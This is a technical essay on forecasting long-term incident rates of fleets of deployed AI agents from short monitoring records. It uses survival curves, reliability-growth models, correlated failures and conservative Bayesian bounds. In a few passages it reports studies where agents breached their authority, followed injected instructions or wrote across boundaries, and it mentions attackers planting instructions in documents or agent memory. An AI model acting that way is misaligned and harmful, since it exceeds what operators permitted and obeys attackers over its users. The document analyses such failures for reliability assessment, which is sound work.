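Repeated incidents can distinguish selection from improvement with age, which first incidents alone can't. A deployment that has just had an incident is more likely than others of the same age to have another if deployments differ in their failure rates, but not if they are alike and improve with age. The table compares these explanations for the two-group fleet, with the same first-incident curve in both columns, assuming that an incident doesn't change a deployment's later failure rate.

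| Time observed | Repeat incidents if deployments differ | Repeat incidents if all are alike |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 2 |
| 1 year | 54 | 27 |
| 3 years | 331 | 120 |

Ninety days of monitoring is too short to tell whether a falling failure rate means the system is getting safer, but a year would probably be enough. An operator who stops logging a deployment after its first incident loses later data that would help answer this.

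The usual model for such data is a shared frailty model, which gives each deployment one hazard multiplier that applies to all its incidents. *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of recurrent adverse events* warns that ignoring differences of this kind can make a treatment's effect look smaller than it is. Hong and colleagues found almost no frailty among California's self-driving cars, so selection between vehicles probably doesn't explain the declines there.

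Incidents may be concentrated in a few deployments because those deployments are persistently failure-prone or because one failure triggers another. Timing helps distinguish the two, since triggered incidents tend to occur close together, while those of a persistently failure-prone deployment are spread over its whole record. Repairs and updates can also lower the later failure rate, so the log needs to include their dates.

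The operator can get an answer much sooner by using covariates. If the failure-prone half of the fleet is the customers who let the agent use a particular tool, splitting the 90-day record by that tool gives about 41 first incidents in one group and 4 or 5 in the other. The operator can then check whether the hazard still falls within each group. A decline that remains may come from improvement or from differences the covariates don't capture. In the marshmallow-test runs of Bogdanov and colleagues, the persona in the prompt strongly affected the hazard, so a hazard pooled over personas would fall because of selection even if each persona's hazard were flat.

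For agents on long tasks, Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at preset checkpoints, and running some instances at two lengths. An operator could do something similar in deployment by checking a random sample of unfinished runs at a set step and grouping the results by task length. This would show whether errors build up during a run or whether longer tasks are harder from the start.

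## What if the system is updated, or one fault affects every copy?

The projections so far assume that the 500 copies in the example fleet fail independently and that the system never changes. But with most AI systems in service, developers replace the model, its instructions or its tools every few weeks, and every copy shares the current version's faults.

### Deployment age, version age and calendar date

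An operator can date an incident in three ways:

- by deployment age, the time since that customer went live,
- by version age, the time since the release of the current version, or
- by calendar date.

Failure rates can vary with deployment age, version age or calendar date, depending on the cause. An agent that accumulates a memory of past conversations may get worse with deployment age. Faults in a new release become rarer with version age if engineers patch them in the following weeks. A new attack, or a redesign of a website the agent uses, reaches old and new customers on the same date.

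If all 500 customers go live on the day of a release, each customer's time in service equals the time since the release, so the operator can't tell which one affects the failure rate. If customers join on different dates, the operator can compare old and new customers on the same version. To separate the effect of the version from that of the date, the operator needs to run two versions at once, as in a staged rollout.

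Suppose the developers release a new version every 30 days, starting on the day the fleet goes live. The monitoring window then contains versions 1 to 3. On day 1,095 the fleet will be running version 37, so a three-year projection covers 34 versions that don't exist when monitoring ends.

### Splitting the record by version

To estimate a hazard for each version, the operator splits every deployment's record at each update. If updates occur on days 30 and 60, a deployment with no incident in 90 days has three records, for days 0–30, 30–60 and 60–90. The second record is left-truncated at age 30 and contributes S₂(60)/S₂(30) to the likelihood, where S₂ is the survival function under version 2. This ratio depends only on version 2's hazard between days 30 and 60. If the deployment instead has an incident on day 50, its second record contributes h₂(50)S₂(50)/S₂(30), where h₂ is version 2's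 hazard, and it has no third record.

The method assumes that the hazard depends only on the deployment's age and current version. This assumption fails if an old version has lasting effects, such as false entries in the agent's memory. It also fails in an accelerated failure time model where a bad version ages a deployment faster, because the chance of reaching day 30 then depends on version 1. Jackson's flexsurv doesn't support covariates that change over time, since it can't link several records of the same unit.

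Suppose 20 of the fleet's 40 incidents occurred under version 1, 12 under version 2 and 8 under version 3. Dividing each count by that version's deployment-days at risk gives hazards of 0.00136, 0.00084 and 0.00057 per day. The three-year estimate then depends on what the operator assumes about future versions.

| Assumption after day 90 | First incident by day 1,095 |
|---|---|
| Each new version's hazard is a third lower than the last one's | 11% |
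| The hazard keeps falling with deployment age (Weibull fit, versions ignored) | 33% |
| Every new version is like version 3 | 48% |
| Every new version is like version 1 | 77% |

Jackson notes that predicting with changing covariates requires knowing when they will change. Here the operator also needs to know how reliable each future version will be. Even the hazard of version 3 is uncertain by about 35%, because it is estimated from eight incidents.

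Pooling data from both versions doesn't avoid the problem. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that the more data an analyst has on an old system, the more slowly a pooled estimate moves toward the new system's failure rate. Suppose the old version had 40 incidents in 43,200 deployment-days and the new one doubles the hazard to 0.00185 per deployment-day. After 30 days, the new version has about 28 incidents in 15,000 deployment-days, but the pooled estimate is only 0.00117. With ten times as much old data, it would be 0.00096, close to the old rate of 0.00093. The paper recommends modeling the expected change between versions, which takes expert judgment.

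### Updates as repairs

Reliability-growth models describe a system that improves because engineers keep fixing it. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reviews their use for American military equipment, which developers repeatedly test and repair. Pan and colleagues apply the same idea to AI systems. They count retraining, a policy revision or a tighter limit on the agent's actions as a repair, and compare the rate of repeated incidents before and after it.

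The most common growth model gives the failure rate after a total test time T as

λ(T) = μβT^(β−1).

The system improves if β is below 1. The formula has the same form as a Weibull hazard, but T refers to the whole testing program, not to one unit. When the repairs stop, the failure rate stays at its last value, and the time to the next failure is exponential.

For the record with 20, 12 and 8 incidents, a Weibull fit gives a shape of about 0.63 and a hazard of 0.00058 per day on day 90. If the developers freeze the system on that day and the hazard keeps falling with deployment age, 33% of deployments will have a first incident within three years, but if the updates caused the fall, the hazard stays at its day-90 level and the figure is 49%.

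New customers would help show which explanation is right. Suppose another 500 join on day 90 and use the frozen version. The operator should expect about 25 first incidents in their first 90 days if the updates caused the fall in the hazard, but about 40 if the hazard depends on deployment age or if the fall came from selection among deployments.

A growth model works better when repairs reach every copy, deployments return to service after an incident, and the failure rate falls after fixes. A survival curve suits first incidents under a single version. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a software manual, makes the same distinction. It warns that failure times may follow a different distribution after a redesign, and that it is not valid to fit a Weibull distribution to the successive failures of one repairable system.

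Growth models also have weaknesses as forecasts. The common formula makes reliability rise smoothly, even during tests in which nobody changes anything, but real repairs change it in steps. According to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which studies outages of machine-learning services, software growth models typically assume a finite number of defects, and some also assume that fixing one never creates another. New versions of AI systems often add abilities as well as fixes, and the National Research Council notes that added functions can make a system less reliable for a time.

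The number of faults an update fixes does not show how much it reduces the failure rate. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

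The National Research Council's panel accepts growth models for planning tests and tracking progress, but doesn't support forecasting with them without thorough validation. It expects validation to show that their forecasts regularly fail "past the very near future." The growth curves for California's self-driving cars gave fairly close forecasts, but only for one year ahead.

### Changes without a new version number

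A system's behavior can change when its official version does not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has documented two such periods.

Anthropic's status report *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that degraded a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and whose effect grew in the last week. Another bug affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a total of three bugs in a service that runs on three hardware platforms. A customer who used Sonnet 4 throughout would have had no update to log when its quality changed.

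In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was three overlapping product changes, while the model's weights stayed the same:

- From March 4 to April 7, the agent put less reasoning effort into tasks by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.
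- From March 26 to April 10, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. As the account quoted by Willison (2026) explains, it deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn instead of once.
- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to write less reduced the quality of its code.

Anthropic says its own tests and internal use didn't reproduce the problems at first. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A 90-day window ending on March 3 would have missed all of this, while one starting the next day would have included a period of poor performance and then a recovery, both unrelated to how long a customer had used the product.

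The version label in an incident log should cover more than the model. Xingyu Zhao also includes the system prompt, text-generation settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing. The procedure for judging incidents needs its own version number, because a new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

These episodes were changes to the product or its infrastructure. Drift, a change in how people use a system or in its surroundings, can alter the failure rate even if the provider changes nothing. In an evaluation that Xingyu Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a customer's questions resembled the first set and 10% the second, a shift to an even split would raise the error rate from 13% to 27%.

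Pan and colleagues list new users, revised policies, changed document collections and altered tool interfaces among the causes of such failures. Attackers can also cause them by planting instructions in documents or in an agent's memory. Once a working attack becomes public, people can try it on every customer's agent, however long the agent has been deployed. Pan and colleagues also recommend watching for accuracy that decays while the inputs stay stable, but they don't estimate how fast this happens. The Claude episodes are evidence of abrupt changes and don't provide a rate of gradual decay that an operator could use in a projection.

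### How many independent deployments are there?

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same things. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two deployments, where the outcome is whether a deployment has an incident during the window. If every pair among m deployments has the same correlation, the variance of the incident count exceeds its value under independence by a factor called the design effect:

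1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 500 deployments and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 5.99, so the fleet provides about as much information as 83 independent deployments. The 95% interval for the share of deployments with an incident by day 90 widens from 5.6–10.4% to 2.2–13.8%.

Even a correlation of 0.01 matters when there are many deployments. If one deployment has an incident, the chance that another has one rises only from 8% to 8.9%, but 500 deployments form 124,750 pairs, and their small covariances add up. Adding customers soon stops helping because the effective number of independent deployments can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. Even 5,000 deployments would count as only 98. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for the information from AI agents that share a base model.

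A single monitoring window is also a poor basis for estimating ρ, because it gives only one observation of whatever affects the whole fleet. Several incidents with the same cause on the same day would suggest that ρ is above zero, but their absence doesn't show that it is zero.

Researchers have measured much higher correlations by giving several models the same task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items in a test of logical inference. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so by the same formula the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies on 568 questions.

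Using different models protects less against shared faults than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

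In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had one agent hand its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. When the first agent used a different company's model, the figure was still 79%.

None of these studies measured ρ for a customer fleet. Their models worked on the same question or mission, while 500 customers mostly send different tasks, so the fleet's outcomes should be much less correlated. Still, the calculation for the example fleet requires a correlation of only 0.01.

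### A fault that strikes the whole fleet

The average correlation between copies gives the variance of the incident count, but not the chance that all copies fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the questions, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 questions, but Chen also proves that groups of models with the same error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often they all fail.

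In the example fleet, a ρ of 0.01 could come from many small faults, each shared by a few customers. It could also come from a chance of about 1 in 1,150 per window that a single fault hits all 500 deployments, which otherwise fail independently. A typical 90-day record would look much the same either way.

Now suppose the hazard is constant until day 200, when a security certificate built into every copy expires and causes an incident in 30% of the deployments that haven't yet had one. About 415 deployments are incident-free by then, so about 125 have their first incident that day, compared with the usual one every two or three days. S(t) drops from 0.83 to 0.58 in a single step, which no GG or GF curve can reproduce. The share of deployments with an incident by day 1,095 is 75%, up from 64% without the expiry.

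If faults like this strike at random, once every three years on average, there is a 92% chance that a 90-day window contains none. For a single customer, averaging over all possible fault dates smooths out the step, and the shared fault adds 0.3/1,095, or about 0.00027 per day, to the hazard. An operator who somehow knew this number could add it to a smooth model and set a fair price for one contract. That price would not help the operator staff the support team, which may face 125 incidents in a day, or insure all 500 customers together.

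### Conditions that never arose during monitoring

Some failures need a trigger, such as an unusual input or a permission the agent didn't have before. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in matching environments with and without particular hazards. The table gives the average share of runs with each kind of failure.

| Failure | Without the hazard | With the hazard |
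|---|---|---|
| Breaching the limits of its authority | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Mishandling a fault | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Following injected instructions | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Writing across a boundary | 0.5% | 24.5% |

An operator who monitored only the environments without hazards would have recorded no breaches of authority, however long they watched. Testing one hazard at a time would also have missed some failures, since 18.9% of the failures in runs that combined hazards occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs.

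If a rare input arrives at a steady rate, the monitoring record at least puts a limit on its frequency. When a condition appears in none of n independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3/n. Suppose each deployment in the example fleet handles 100 tasks a day. The monitoring window then covers 4.5 million tasks, so the limit for a condition that never appeared is about 1 in 1.5 million. At that limit, the condition would occur about 33 times in the roughly 50 million tasks of the remaining 1,005 days. If the agent fails in 43% of those cases, there would be up to about 14 incidents.

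This limit doesn't apply to a new permission. If the operator lets the agent issue refunds starting on day 120, the share of tasks in which it could issue a wrong refund rises from zero to a level that depends on the customers' work. The 4.5 million earlier tasks provide no evidence of how often it will issue wrong refunds.

### A frozen version over a short horizon

An operator could reasonably reply that these problems are manageable if the version is frozen, customers keep using it in the same way, and the forecast covers only the next few weeks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says "a central question" for statistical claims about software is whether successive runs of a program are independent and follow the same distribution. Xingyu Zhao considers it justifiable to assume this when tasks come independently from a stable mix, the configuration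 stays fixed, the system resets between tasks, and failures are judged accurately.

Tests of AI agents provide some supporting evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues also checked whether a failure on one mission changed the chance of failure on the next ten. Failures on successive missions were nearly independent, although failures of two agents working on the same mission were strongly dependent. The largest design effect across successive missions was 1.15, so 1,000 of them gave as much information as at least 870 independent missions. The test could not detect a fault that raised the failure rate equally on every mission.

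The choice of curve also matters less over a short horizon. For days 90 to 120, a Weibull model of the example fleet predicts about 8 first incidents with a shape parameter of 0.7, 13 with a shape of 1 and 17 with a shape of 1.3. With the same shapes, the predicted probability that a system has had its first incident by day 1,095 ranges from 38% to 88%.

Several observations would support the operator's position:

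- The configuration log shows no change to any part of the system, including the provider's defaults.
- A fixed set of test tasks, repeated every day, keeps the same pass rate.
- The mix of tasks and users in the last month resembles that of the first two.
- Incidents have separate causes, and their daily counts vary no more than a Poisson model allows.
- A model fitted to the first 60 days predicts the number of incidents in the next 30.

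The last check is weak in a fleet this small. A constant hazard predicts about 13 incidents between days 60 and 90, but any count from about 5 to 21 would be consistent with it. The checks also can't reveal a fault whose trigger hasn't happened yet. The operator can test for foreseeable triggers, such as a tool outage, an expired password or a session left idle overnight, by deliberately causing them in a test copy.

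## How far ahead can a claim reach, and how should it be stated?

If we assume nothing about the days after monitoring ends, the example fleet's record shows only that between 8% and 100% of deployments will have a first incident within three years. A constant rate is the mildest assumption that narrows this range usefully. Confidence gained before launch and records and judgments about later years can narrow it further, but each needs its own justification.

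### Incidents that have not happened yet

Operators often worry most about a kind of incident they have never seen. Suppose none of the fleet's 40 incidents was a severe one, such as an unauthorized payment. The operator returned deployments to service after lesser incidents, so it monitored all 500 for severe ones throughout the 90-day window. The exposure is 500 × 90 = 45,000 deployment-days.

If severe incidents occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in an exposure of T is exp(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is 3.0, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/T. For the fleet, this limit is one severe incident per 15,000 deployment-days, which gives each deployment at most a 7% chance of a severe incident over three years.

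The limit assumes that monitoring would have caught any severe incident and that deployments fail independently. If one fault could affect every copy at once, 500 copies watched over the same 90 days count as a single 90-day trial. The upper limit on the rate of such faults is then 3/90 per day, or one every 30 days, which leaves the risk over three years almost unconstrained.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how long the next incident-free run is likely to last. They also assume a constant rate, but they describe the observer's uncertainty about it with a gamma distribution that has parameters a and b. After an incident-free exposure of t₀, the chance of a further incident-free exposure of t is

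((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

For an observer with no prior knowledge, this becomes t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of going another t₀ without an incident is one half.

The formula gives a 2.4% chance that a given deployment will have a severe incident over three years. The chance that all 500 deployments get through another 90 days without one is 50%, and the chance that they get through the remaining 1,005 days is 8%. An operator who wants a 90% chance of a clean period across the fleet can look only 10 days ahead. An operator can therefore use the same record to support a three-year claim to one customer, but hardly any claim to an insurer who covers all the deployments.

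These figures assume that the rate stays constant, and Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious way to allow for doubt about such assumptions. The analyst estimates the probability that the assumption holds and treats system failure as certain if it is false. If the operator is 90% sure that the rate will stay constant, the three-year chance of failure for one deployment rises from 2.4% to about 12%. Most of that 12% comes from doubt about the assumption, which more monitoring under the same conditions would do little to reduce.

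### Why testing alone runs out

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about aircraft and similar systems, some of which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds to a billion more. To end a thousand-hour test believing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer must have believed it almost from the start.

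Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA by calculating test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Their calculation assumes that each input has the same probability of causing a failure. They note that testing would take even longer if that probability changed during a mission, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage.

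Butler and Finelli found one favorable case, a system that receives inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. Many AI agents fit this description. To show that the chance of a severe incident is at most 1% per deployment over three years, at 100 tasks a day, an operator would need about 33 million tasks without a severe incident, roughly seven times as many as the fleet handled in its 90 days. At five minutes a task, 1,000 test copies could finish them in under four months. But someone has to check every result, and the test tasks have to resemble customers' tasks. The tests also can't show how an agent behaves after a year of accumulating memory or of changes in the outside world.

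Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control program that engineers repaired after each failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while the rest take longer to find and fixing them makes less difference.

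In 1996, Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived a worst-case bound from this pattern. Suppose a program starts with N faults, each causing failures at its own constant rate λ. The chance that a fault is still hidden after an exposure of T is exp(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λ·exp(−λT). This contribution is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT), with e about 2.72. The program's expected failure rate is therefore at most N/(eT), whatever the individual rates are.

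If the example fleet's system began with 100 faults, and engineers fixed each one in every copy as soon as it caused an incident, the expected incident rate after 45,000 deployment-days would be at most 0.00082 per deployment-day. With no further changes, the chance of an incident in a given deployment over the next 1,005 days would be at most 56%. This bound requires knowing the number of faults and assumes perfect repairs and unchanged use, but it doesn't require choosing a family of curves. For a language model, it isn't clear what would count as one fault, and retraining to correct one behavior can spoil others.

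### Adding confidence gained before launch

An operator usually has some reason for confidence before launch, such as test results or a separate safety check that blocks large payments. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge without requiring a complete prior distribution for the failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to self-driving cars.

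The assessor states one belief, that with probability θ the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions fit this belief, and the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Suppose the claim is that the rate is below some p, which is higher than ε. After an exposure of T with no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on ε itself and the rest just above p. Of all the rates that would make the claim false, one just above p is the most likely to leave a clean record. The confidence in the claim is then

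θ/(θ + (1 − θ)·exp(−(p − ε)T)).

American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the 3/T rule, claiming with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues set a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. If the assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the car meets this goal, 69 million miles are enough. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the requirement rises to 476 million.

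Suppose the example fleet's goal is a failure rate ε that is a tenth of the 3/T limit. After the 90 clean days, an operator who was initially 90% sure of meeting the goal can be 99% confident that the true rate is below the limit. One who was 50% sure can be 94% confident, and one who was 10% sure can be only 62% confident. Because the result depends on this initial confidence, θ, the operator should publish it and the evidence behind it. No amount of clean operation can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the stated belief doesn't distinguish between rates below ε.

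This model still assumes a constant rate, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) makes explicit, and it also treats miles as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* drops the independence assumption and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures.

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) plots the chance of passing the next t demands after n failure-free ones. The chance rises with n/t, the ratio of past to future exposure, and with the strength of the prior belief. Bishop and colleagues use this relationship in a scheme called "confidence bootstrapping", which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes. The developer deploys in stages and makes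 a claim only for a limited "confidence horizon", which can lengthen as failure-free operation accumulates. An AI operator could do the same by adding customers or permissions only as fast as the failure-free record grows.

Sometimes it is easier to add safeguards so that a weaker claim is enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never credit safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, so plants also need separate protection. A payment limit that the agent can't change would provide similar protection.

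### Background hazards and cure

Bounds can rule out high failure rates, but people setting a budget or writing a contract need an estimate. Medical analysts make such estimates by adding information from outside the trial.

The most common source is the general population's death rates for people of the same age, sex and calendar year. Excess hazard models, like those fitted to the Swedish cancer cohorts, estimate only the extra risk from the disease and add it to these background rates. The patients' projected hazard can then never fall below the background rate.

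A cure model also assumes that some patients will never die of the disease, so its survival curve levels off above zero. Multiplying that curve by background survival gives overall survival.

*Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models* (Sweeting, Rutherford and colleagues, 2023) fitted seven standard families, including the generalized gamma, to deaths in a German breast cancer study with at most 7.3 years of follow-up. For patients with less aggressive tumors, the estimated average survival within 30 years ranged from 7.5 years under the Gompertz to 14.3 under the exponential. By year 20, the Gompertz hazard was 74.5 times the average rate. Adding background death rates alone did little to narrow the range, but allowing for cure as well narrowed it to 13.5 to 17.5 years.

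The second range is narrower partly because all seven models now share the cure assumption. The assumption also raised most of the estimates, since nearly all of the second range lies above the first. Sweeting and colleagues stress that the study data can't show whether cure is real. The estimated cured share was between 58% and 67% in five model families, but zero in the generalized gamma, which fitted best. The generalized gamma curve already allowed a very low late hazard, so no cured group was needed.

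Kim, Sweeting and colleagues (2024), in *General Population Mortality Adjustment in Survival Extrapolation of Cancer Trials*, fitted the same kinds of model to two to six years of Swedish breast cancer data and compared the projections with 15-year outcomes. Cure models were the most accurate in stages I to III. In stage IV, where cure is implausible, excess hazard models without cure did better. The averaged projections from the cure models were off by up to 19%, compared with about 5% for the models without cure.

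The model must also correctly relate the patients' risk to that of the outside population. Benaglia, Jackson and Sharples (2015), in *Survival extrapolation in the presence of cause specific hazards*, simulated patients who had a higher risk of death from one disease but the ordinary risk from everything else. Some of the fitted models wrongly treated the patients' risk from all causes as a fixed multiple of the population's. In the worst case, estimated mean survival was 14.2 years instead of 19.8, an error of 28%, and none of the 50 simulated intervals contained the true value.

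### Registries, experts and survextrap

Disease registries follow similar patients for longer than trials do, but few registry patients may closely match those in a trial. In *The use of registry data to extrapolate overall survival results*, Martina, Abrams and colleagues (2019) wanted to extend a melanoma trial of 502 patients. Applying the trial's entry criteria to American registry and insurance records left them with 47 patients on standard care and 84 on the new treatment, all over 66. Registries also describe the past, so in *Network Meta Analysis of Mean Survival*, Apsemidis, Mavridis and Demiris (2025) use forecasts of future death rates, although they expect this to make little practical difference in stable populations.

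Experts can estimate outcomes for years that have no data. Cope, Ayers and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, asked seven doctors to estimate survival after a new cell therapy for childhood leukemia, when 1.5 years of trial data were available. For each year from two to five, the doctors gave the highest plausible survival, then the lowest, then the most likely value. This order makes it harder to choose one number first and put a narrow range around it.

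Combining the experts' answers with the trial data gave estimated survival of 67.5% at two years and 54.9% at five years (interval 24.5% to 80.5%). Longer follow-up put two-year survival at 66%. This agreement is encouraging, but it tests the experts' predictions only six months beyond the data they had seen. Six of the seven experts also came from the trial's own network, much as an AI operator might ask the engineers who built the agent.

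Jackson's survextrap software can combine all these sources in one model and lets the hazard keep changing after the trial ends. It models the hazard with a spline, which is a weighted sum of smooth, overlapping bumps. The model initially assumes that the hazard is probably close to constant, but the data can change that estimate.

The software takes outside information as counts, in the form "of n people alive at time u, r were still alive at time v". It treats a judgment in the same way. Suppose an AI operator's engineers believe that 80% of deployments with no incident in their first year will also have none in their second, and are 95% sure that the true figure is between 60% and 94%. This judgment carries about as much weight as a record of 20 such deployments, 16 of which had no incident in their second year. Expressing a judgment as a count makes it easy to see whether it will outweigh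 the data.

In Jackson's cancer example, adding registry data to the trial raised the estimated average survival within 20 years from 5.11 to 5.76 years and narrowed the interval to less than half its width, at 5.04 to 6.57. The calculation assumes that registry patients survive as well as the trial's control group. This can't be checked properly because the registry counts begin at year five, when the trial ends. Jackson had to rely on judgment about how long the treatment's benefit would last. The estimated gain over 20 years was 1.08 years if the effect lasted and 0.81 if it faded within a year of the trial's end.

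### What could serve as outside information for AI?

An operator has no life tables for AI agents, but some incidents have a background rate. Suppose 10 of the fleet's 40 incidents happened because a customer's password or license had expired, and the customers' other software has had the same problem at the same rate for five years. That part of the hazard is about 0.00023 per day, and the operator has good reason to project it. Even if the agent itself caused no more incidents after day 90, 27% of deployments would have a first incident within three years. The outside record therefore raises the lower end of the range from 8% to 27%. It doesn't change the upper end, because it contains no information about the agent's own faults.

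The counterpart of a cured patient would be a deployment that can never have an incident. An operator may be able to identify such deployments more easily than a doctor can identify cured patients. For example, if only customers who use the refund tool are at risk, the operator can identify them from the settings instead of estimating their share from the shape of a curve.

Earlier versions of a system are the closest substitute for a registry. They can show whether incidents become more common in a deployment's second year, for example because its memory fills with errors. But an analyst has to decide how similar the new version is to them, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no accepted way to measure this for software. Even a perfect history of releases supports only a modest claim. If all n previous versions met a reliability target, and the analyst initially considers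 every success rate equally likely, the probability that the next version will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five versions. The formula also assumes that the new version comes from the same process as the old ones, which is doubtful after a change of base model.

Some extensions of conservative Bayesian inference apply evidence from an old software version to a new one by assuming that the new version is an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is risky because a bad fix can raise the failure rate by any amount, and confidence in a fix comes only from running the system for a long time afterwards.

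Human error rates are useful mainly for setting a target. Zhao and colleagues used the rate for human drivers as a standard to test against, but a self-driving car's rate could be higher or lower. Life tables, by contrast, can limit a projection because patients seldom have a lower death rate than healthy people of the same age. Human and AI errors may also follow different patterns over time. A clerk gains experience on the job and makes mistakes separately from other clerks, while copies of an agent can all make the same mistake on the same day.

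An engineer who stress-tests a bridge with more than its normal traffic can infer that it will carry lighter loads. Software has no comparable scale of load, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs. Littlewood and Strigini therefore regard stress testing as a way to find faults more than to measure reliability. A test with planted hazards can estimate how often an AI agent fails when it meets one, but the operator needs data from real use to estimate how often customers' agents will meet such hazards.

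### What NICE asks of a projection

For British drug appraisals, NICE's Technical Support Document 14 (Latimer, 2011) recommends comparing several families of curves, justifying the part beyond the data with outside evidence and clinical judgment, and showing the results under other plausible curves. Sweeting and colleagues note that analysts comparing two treatments should normally use the same type of curve for both.

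Technical Support Document 21, from 2020, covers flexible methods such as splines, excess hazards and cure models. Jackson cites its warning about extrapolating splines, whose shape comes from the data rather than knowledge of a mechanism. NICE also wants extrapolations to have "both clinical and biological plausibility" and to agree with outside data, but Cope and colleagues object that it doesn't say how to achieve this.

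Sweeting and colleagues recommend plotting the projected hazard over the whole horizon, because an absurd late hazard is hard to see in a survival curve. When several curves fit the 90 days of data about equally well, an AI operator can show engineers the late hazard from each curve and ask what could cause it. A curve that nobody can explain may still be right, but it shouldn't be the only one in the report.

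### A report on the example fleet

An operator could report the fleet's results in six steps. Suppose the 40 incidents are spread evenly over the window.

1. Define the incident and give the exposure. An incident is any wrong result that a person had to correct, or any action outside the customer's written permissions. The operator fixed this definition before launch and watched 500 deployments of one version for 90 days, which gave 43,200 deployment-days up to the first incident or the end of the window.

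2. Give the observed rate before any projection. Forty deployments, or 8%, had a first incident, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 10.4% if deployments fail independently. None of the incidents was severe, so the upper limit for severe ones is one per 15,000 deployment-days.

3. Tie the horizon to the window. In the Weibull model, uncertainty about the level of the hazard and uncertainty about its shape contribute equally to the error when the forecast reaches e times the length of the window, here day 245. After that, the shape matters more. The operator therefore makes a numerical forecast to day 180 and treats anything after day 245 as a set of scenarios, unless outside records support one of them.

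4. Show several tails and the reason for each. The table counts first incidents among the 460 deployments that had none by day 90. The Weibull shapes are the ends of the 95% interval from the fleet's own record.

| Tail after day 90 | Reason to consider it | First incidents, days 90–180 | First incident by day 1,095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Same version and a steady mix of tasks | 37 | 64% |
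| Falling hazard (Weibull shape 0.71) | Failure-prone deployments have their incidents early | 24 | 39% |
| Rising hazard (Weibull shape 1.33) | Errors build up in the agent's memory | 55 | 90% |
| Hazard halves | The next release fixes common faults | 19 | 42% |
| Hazard doubles | The next release adds riskier tools | 71 | 86% |
| Constant hazard, plus one fault that hits 30% of incident-free deployments | All copies share a certificate or a supplier | 164 | 75% |

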